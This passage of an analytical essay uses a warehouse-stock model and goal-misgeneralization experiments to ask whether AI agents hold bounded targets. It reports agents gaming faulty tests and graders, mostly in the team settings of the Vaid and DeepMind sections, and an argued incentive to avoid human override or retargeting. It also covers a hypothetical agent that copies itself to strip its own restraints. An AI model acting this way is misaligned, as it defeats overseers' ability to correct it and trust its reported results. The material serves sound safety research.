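To tell counting from the alternatives, researchers could change how much a model has written without changing how far its reasoning has progressed. Suppose a model usually writes 2,000 tokens on a question. They could pause it at 1,000, rewrite its reasoning so far in 1,500 tokens without adding or removing steps, and then let it continue.

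At 1,500 tokens, a model with a planned total of 2,000 will write another 500. A different model might stop when it has stated and checked an answer. It has as much work left as before, so it will write about 1,000 more tokens and finish at 2,500. The compensation ratio is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second. The researchers can also condense the first 1,000 tokens to 500. The model with a planned total will then write 1,500 more, while the model that stops at a checked answer will again write about 1,000.

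The content has to stay the same because changing it can look like compensation. If the researchers delete a useful step, the model may have to work it out again, which brings the total length back up even if the model had no planned length. If they add text that helps solve the problem, the model will finish sooner. The early-answer experiment in *The termination circuit* can't measure compensation because it changed what the model had said and hardly changed the length. Rewriting may also disturb the model even when the length stays the same, so the researchers need a comparison in which they reword the text but keep its length.

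A ratio between 0 and 1 would be harder to interpret. Suppose the probability of stopping after each token rises in proportion to the length of the text, and the model averages 2,000 tokens. Runs that reach 1,000 tokens will continue for about 1,290 more on average. If the researchers expand the text to 1,500 tokens, the model will write about 1,080 more. Adding 500 tokens therefore shortens the remainder by about 210, a ratio of about 0.42, although the model has no planned total. A pressure that rose more steeply would bring the ratio closer to 1.

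L1 would be a useful check on the method. If L1 counts tokens, it should compensate for the longer or shorter text and still finish near the requested length. If it only adopts a style at the start, it should miss that length by roughly the number of tokens added or removed. The same test on an ordinary reasoning model would then show whether it behaves in either of these ways.

Even full compensation would not show that Sheng and colleagues' vector encodes the planned amount. To test that, researchers could add the vector only before the reasoning begins, see whether the model settles on a new total, and then expand or condense the text midway. If the model returned to the new total, the vector would have changed the planned amount. If the vector changed the length but the model didn't compensate for the edit, the vector would more likely have changed how readily the model stops.

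## What each mechanism predicts when conditions change

An agent with a planned amount and an agent that stops under growing pressure can behave alike while conditions stay the same. When conditions change, how the agents differ depends on what changed. Each of the four warehouse agents from the behavioural tests holds 100 units, the holding cost is 1 per unit, and a tenth of the stock leaves every day. The first four rows of the table show where each agent's stock would settle after a single change. The last row shows what people would have to do to bring the stock down to 80.

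| Change | Represented target | Run-time trade-off | Fixed stopping habit | Balance of outside pressures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding cost falls to 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Daily losses halve | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| The agent becomes more skilled | 100, with less variation | Higher, if effort was one of its costs | 100, unless new training removes the habit | Higher, if it was already buying all it could |
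| The stock report misses a fifth of the goods | 125 | 125 | 100, if it goes by the bays | 100 |
| People want 80 units | Change the stored number | Raise the holding cost to 1.25 | Shrink each bay to 16 places | Take away 2 units a day |

### When an opposing cost disappears

Cheaper storage and smaller losses each remove a limit on stock, but for different agents. If storage becomes free, the cost-weighing agent will keep buying until it runs out of money, space or suppliers. If customers stopped coming and nothing spoiled, the constant buyer's stock would grow by 10 units a day for as long as the agent ran. Developers can't predict either outcome just from knowing that an agent's moderation comes from a balance. They also need to know which pressure counteracts the buying.

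The target agent and the habit agent don't respond to either change. This prevents runaway buying but can leave them with too much or too little stock. Under the logarithmic benefit used earlier, the best stock at the original holding cost earns about 361 points. If the cost rises to 10, the best stock is 10 units, and an agent that still keeps 100 scores about 670 points less than it could. If the cost falls to 0.1, an agent that keeps 100 units scores only about 140 points less than it could.

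Trained agents can also keep a behaviour after the reason for it has gone. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, describes a game in which an agent gains points for collecting apples and loses points when monsters attack, unless it has picked up a shield. The training episodes were so short that monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, when only apples were worth anything.

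### The argument from growing skill

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects anecdotes about systems that exploited flaws in their environments, concludes that designers can rely less on typical constraints as an optimiser becomes more capable. Applied to moderation, the argument has four premises:

1. The agent stops where one more unit would cost more than it is worth.
2. Part of that cost comes from difficulty, such as time, effort and failed attempts.
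3. Greater skill makes difficult things cheaper.
4. The benefit of an extra unit stays the same.

If all four are true, a more skilled agent will stop later. How much later depends on the second premise. Suppose each unit costs f in fees and d/s in effort, where s is the agent's skill. With the same benefit as before, the best stock is

x = 100/(f + d/s)

If f is 0.8 and d is 0.2, a tenfold gain in skill raises the agent's stock from 100 units to 122, and no further gain can raise it above 125. If f is 0.2 and d is 0.8, the same gain raises the stock from 100 to 357, with a limit of 500. The stock can grow without limit only if difficulty accounts for the whole cost.

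The first premise is false for an agent with a reachable target, which will use its skill to stay closer to 100. It is also false for the habit agent, though new skill usually comes from further training, which may erase the habit. A target doesn't always protect against growing skill. An agent might have a target of 300 units and hold 100 because it can't manage more. As it improves, its stock will rise towards 300, and its developers will discover that it had seemed moderate only because it couldn't reach its goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the related point that, for wrong goals in general, a policy that predicts the world better can also plan more competently towards the wrong thing.

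Skill can also make an agent more moderate. An agent that had overlooked a spoilage cost of 0.25 per unit will cut its stock from 100 to 80 once it notices. The fourth premise may fail too, because a buyer who forecasts demand well needs less stock in reserve. If better forecasts reduced the benefit from 100 ln x to 60 ln x, the best stock at a cost of 1 per unit would fall to 60.

The most important exception is a drawback that the agent weighs and that skill does not reduce. An agent that counts it as bad when its goods crowd the neighbouring businesses would stay moderate, because becoming better at buying doesn't make the crowding any less bad. An agent that counts only the storage fee may learn to avoid it by leaving goods in lorries outside, and could then keep buying more. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that more capable models find more sophisticated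 ways to score well without doing what their developers intended, which is a reason to worry about any restraint that depends on a fee or a score.

An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* shows how an agent can upset a balance of outside pressures by becoming more skilled. The agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing, so the best policy was to leave enough for regrowth. At first the agent was bad at chopping, so the forest stayed well stocked. As it improved, it cut down trees faster than they could grow back and destroyed the forest. An observer who saw only the early stage might have thought the agent was managing the forest sustainably.

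An example with invented numbers shows how abrupt such a change could be. Suppose a forest has room for 100 trees, and T standing trees produce 0.4T(1 − T/100) new ones a day. Regrowth is fastest at 50 trees, when it reaches 10 a day. Starting from a full forest, an agent that can fell 6 trees a day will leave about 82 standing. With the same goal, it will leave about 66 if it can fell 9 a day, but none if it can fell 11, because regrowth never exceeds 10.

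In the tree experiment, the agent kept learning throughout, and it recovered after the forest eventually grew back. *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a forum post about these experiments, explains why continued learning isn't a safeguard. Whenever a system acts, its past experience serves as training and the present situation as a test, and a bad enough action can prevent any later correction.

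AI companies face a practical version of this problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument about misalignment with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic lists as one limitation of the argument that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Because the argument rests partly on what models can't yet do, it has to be reassessed for every more capable model.

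### When the measurement is wrong

If the stock report misses one unit in five, the target agent buys until the report shows 100 units, when the warehouse holds 125. The cost-weighing agent correctly calculates that 100 units is the best level, but it also ends up with 125 because it relies on the same report. The constant buyer doesn't use the report, so the error can't affect its purchases.

A slow drift in the report is harder to notice than a sudden error. If the report understates the amount by one more unit each day, the target agent will hold about 200 units after 100 days. The report will have shown about 100 throughout, so the agent will seem to be holding its target closely to developers who monitor it with the same report.

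The agent that regulates stock best can also fail worst when its stock report is wrong. If the report sticks at 70, an agent that orders whatever seems to be missing will buy 30 units a day, and with a tenth of the stock leaving daily, the warehouse will settle at 300. An integral controller, which adds up past shortfalls, will never settle. At the earlier setting of 0.05, its daily order will grow by 1.5 units every day. Both agents have a bounded goal, but neither can detect that it has reached it. Similarly, the brains of mice that can't make leptin receive no signal that the mice have any fat.

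*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a real automatic process that rewrote an agent's prompt to increase the agent's agreement with an AI judge. The agent correctly flagged missing tax clauses, but a corrupted label made this look like a false alarm. The process then removed the tax-compliance rules from the prompt, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at its job. The process was maximising a score rather than holding a level, but a faulty reading has the same effect on any feedback loop, because each correction moves the system further from where it should be.

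### When people try to change the level

Taking away 2 units a day brings the constant buyer's stock down to 80. The target agent orders 2 more a day to replace them, so the people who wanted less stock pay for extra goods. This happens even if the agent neither understands nor objects to what they want. To reduce the stock, they have to change the target, which is easy if it is a setting and much harder if it exists only in the network's weights.

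Retraining may not fully replace an old target. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find a coloured shape in a maze, then retrained copies of them to find a different one. They tested the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. The retrained agents still valued features of their first goal, such as its shape, even when the second goal lacked those features. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned less about the second goal's new features. These agents chose between objects, not amounts, but the result suggests testing a retrained warehouse agent in an unfamiliar building. An agent retrained from 100 units to 80 may keep 80 in familiar buildings but drift back towards 100 in a new one.

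An agent that plans ahead might also try to prevent the change. If it expects people to lower its target to 80, it can predict that the stock will end up 20 units below its current target. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent has an incentive to avoid human override whatever objective it actually acquired, even an ordinary one. *Goal Misgeneralization* gives the hypothetical example of a scheduling assistant that learned to book restaurants before the pandemic and keeps pressing for them when its user would rather meet by video.

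### The dispute over homeostatic agents

Pihlakas, whose BioBlue experiments asked language models to hold a level near a target, thinks that AI agents should be homeostatic. They would keep several quantities near their targets, as an animal does with food, water and warmth. A simple reward for such an agent is

reward = −Σ wᵢ(targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

where wᵢ is the importance of the ith quantity. Too much of anything lowers the reward, just as too little does. Squaring the differences makes one large deviation worse than several small ones. With equal weights of 1, being 10 units off on one quantity costs 100 points, while being 5 off on two costs 50. The agent therefore has a reason not to neglect everything else to perfect one quantity. Once every quantity is near its target it can rest, so Pihlakas expects it to have less reason to take extreme measures or resist interruption.

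Critics in an online discussion of homeostatic agents argue that if such an agent also cares about staying in range later, it is still a maximiser, because it can always make staying in range a little more likely.

Suppose the warehouse agent wants the stock to stay between 90 and 110 units, and each day there is a probability p that something will push it out of that range. The probability of getting through a year without leaving that range is (1 − p)³⁶⁵. At p = 0.001, it is 69%. Better locks that reduced p to 0.0001 would raise it to 96%, and guards who reduced p to 0.00001 would raise it to 99.6%. It never reaches 100%, so the agent always has something to gain from more security, even though the amount of stock it wants is bounded.

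"Keep 100 units in the warehouse" could describe a goal about the present stock or one about the stock at all future times. An agent that cares only about today's stock has no reason to add locks or guards, so the two sides are describing different goals.

A third version of the goal lies between them. One defender of homeostatic agents suggests that they would act only when they predict a quantity will leave its acceptable range, and would stop once the prediction is acceptable again. For example, the warehouse agent might act only if the risk over the next 30 days exceeded 5%. At p = 0.001 the risk is 3%, so it would do nothing. But it could take drastic action if the risk stayed above 5% whatever it did, so its designers would also need to limit how hard it tries.

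Pihlakas would rely on the agent's other objectives to limit its search for security. Guards cost money, and the second improvement in the example added far less than the first, so an agent with other uses for the money should stop at some point. This reply holds as long as security stays expensive. But it makes the restraint a run-time trade-off, so the argument from growing skill applies to it. If a more capable agent can secure the warehouse with almost no loss to its other aims, it has little reason to stop.

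One critic illustrates this point with an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds all effort slightly unpleasant. It won't build a fortress around the bin, because that is too much work, but it might copy its own code, delete the part that makes effort unpleasant, and let the copy build the fortress. Pihlakas answers that the original agent remains responsible for whatever the copy does and should count any damage to its own other objectives. That holds if the agent weighs the damage itself, but nothing would stop an agent that was held back only by effort. Pihlakas also doubts that anyone who orders 100 paperclips wants them guarded forever. They probably want to take the paperclips away and use them, in which case the task ends on delivery and the agent has no stock left to protect.

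The critics' second argument is that an agent with no concern for the future wouldn't be very capable. This is partly right, since a buyer who looks only at today's shelf can't order ahead for the holidays. But planning a month ahead requires concern only for the next month. The remaining disagreement is about what training produces. One critic expects a large network to learn both short-term drives and long-term aims, and expects the long-term aims to win whenever a decision affects only the distant future. The defender asks what would have strengthened those aims if such decisions were rare in training and earned little reward. Neither offers an experiment that would settle this.

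They also disagree about manipulation. Someone who tampers with the signals a homeostatic agent relies on can control what it does, as the faulty stock report showed. The defender replies that a maximiser with mistaken beliefs about the world can be manipulated in the same way. The warehouse example supports this reply, since the cost-weighing agent and the target agent both overfilled the building.

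### Goals that come apart outside training

Both sides of that dispute assume that developers know which goal an agent has. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations, including the maze agent that passed the cheese on its way to the top-right corner.

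Their most relevant experiment for bounded goals involved keys and chests. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful and collecting them all looked reasonable. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys shown in its on-screen inventory.

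In another game, the agent had to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. They then made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, assigned its highest values to positions just before the wall. The policy had learned to go right, even though the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, and neither had learned to track the coin. A researcher who looked for the warehouse agent's target in its critic could similarly find a number that doesn't match how the agent orders.

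These experiments show what quantity an agent pursues more clearly than how it pursues it. *Goal Misgeneralization* defines the failure by behaviour and doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally. Langosco and colleagues tested a way to tell goal pursuit from a memorised routine by comparing how well each explains an agent's path through a grid. The test gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed both to an agent that always went to the goal's old position and to one that found the goal wherever it was. It gave 7% to an agent that had memorised a single route. The test separates a fixed sequence of moves from flexible pursuit, but it may not distinguish a run-time trade-off from a represented target, because both can be flexible.

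Developers also cannot easily predict which features of the training goal an agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it was mostly following colour. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour. Yet those agents had consistent preferences, although nothing in training had required this. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to give every object a score for that agent. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Agents outside their training conditions may therefore have stable preferences that their developers never intended.

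Varied training helps an agent pursue the intended goal when conditions change. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the test. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that an agent trained in an environment that fits two substantially different goals may pursue the wrong one elsewhere.

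Rare cases may still have too little influence on training, because standard methods maximise the average reward. Suppose the warehouse agent always keeps 100 units and the holding cost is 0.5 on 1% of training days. On those days the agent scores 19.3 points less than it could, which lowers its average by only about 0.2 points. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls this kind of gap regret, and studies training that instead minimises the largest regret over all environments. Such training would concentrate on the days with the low holding cost until the agent learned to respond to it. The paper proves that a policy close to the best average can still misgeneralise, while one that nearly minimises the largest regret can't. In its grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they didn't always find such a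 policy. These methods can also train the agent only on conditions the training environment can produce.

### Restraint that depends on other agents

Developers may not think of an agent's teammates as one of the conditions that can change. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The agents had instructions not to give the tests any special treatment and to report a problem they couldn't solve as specified. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated to pass the faulty test. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

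The study included 20,111 agents in 17 experiments, but about 80% of them ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. An accepted cheat also made the other OpenAI models and two open models more likely to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid considers two explanations, and there is evidence for both. The "accepted" label may act as permission, or the record may simply show agents a method that works. When lone agents read one sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who had an empty record and no such sentence. When an audit note reversed the acceptance of a cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But showing lone agents a working cheat with no author or label raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

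The experiments show that restraint can depend on an agent's surroundings, but they don't show which mechanism produced it. If the agent weighed the pros and cons of cheating at run time, permission would make cheating seem to have fewer drawbacks, and a working example would make it easier. If honesty was a habit, it might have depended on a cue that was missing once the record contained a cheat. Or the agent might have aimed all along to get its work accepted, and changed only its belief about what would be accepted. The experiments are also only an analogy for bounded goals, not a direct test, because the cheating concerned a rule rather than an amount.

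Vaid applied a probe for statements that cheating was permitted to the internals of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission, the accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The confidence intervals overlap, so this only weakly supports the idea that the label acts as permission.

Much of the change seems to have lasted only as long as the conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem with an empty record 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record was also empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The models' weights were the same in all these conditions, so an agent's limit can shift during a single task without retraining, and a new copy may have the original limit.

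In networks of 256 agents, where no work was labelled as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so this too depended on the task. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record contained an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the cheat was labelled as accepted.

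Google DeepMind saw something similar in a group of 100 agents working on 71 open problems. Its researchers, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), say the group had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Some agents were reluctant to exploit it at first but did so under competitive pressure, and within 27 minutes the group had got the other 34 marked as solved. Anderson concludes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups. A warehouse agent that keeps 100 units when tested alone might fill the building after reading that a neighbouring agent's stock of 300 had been approved.
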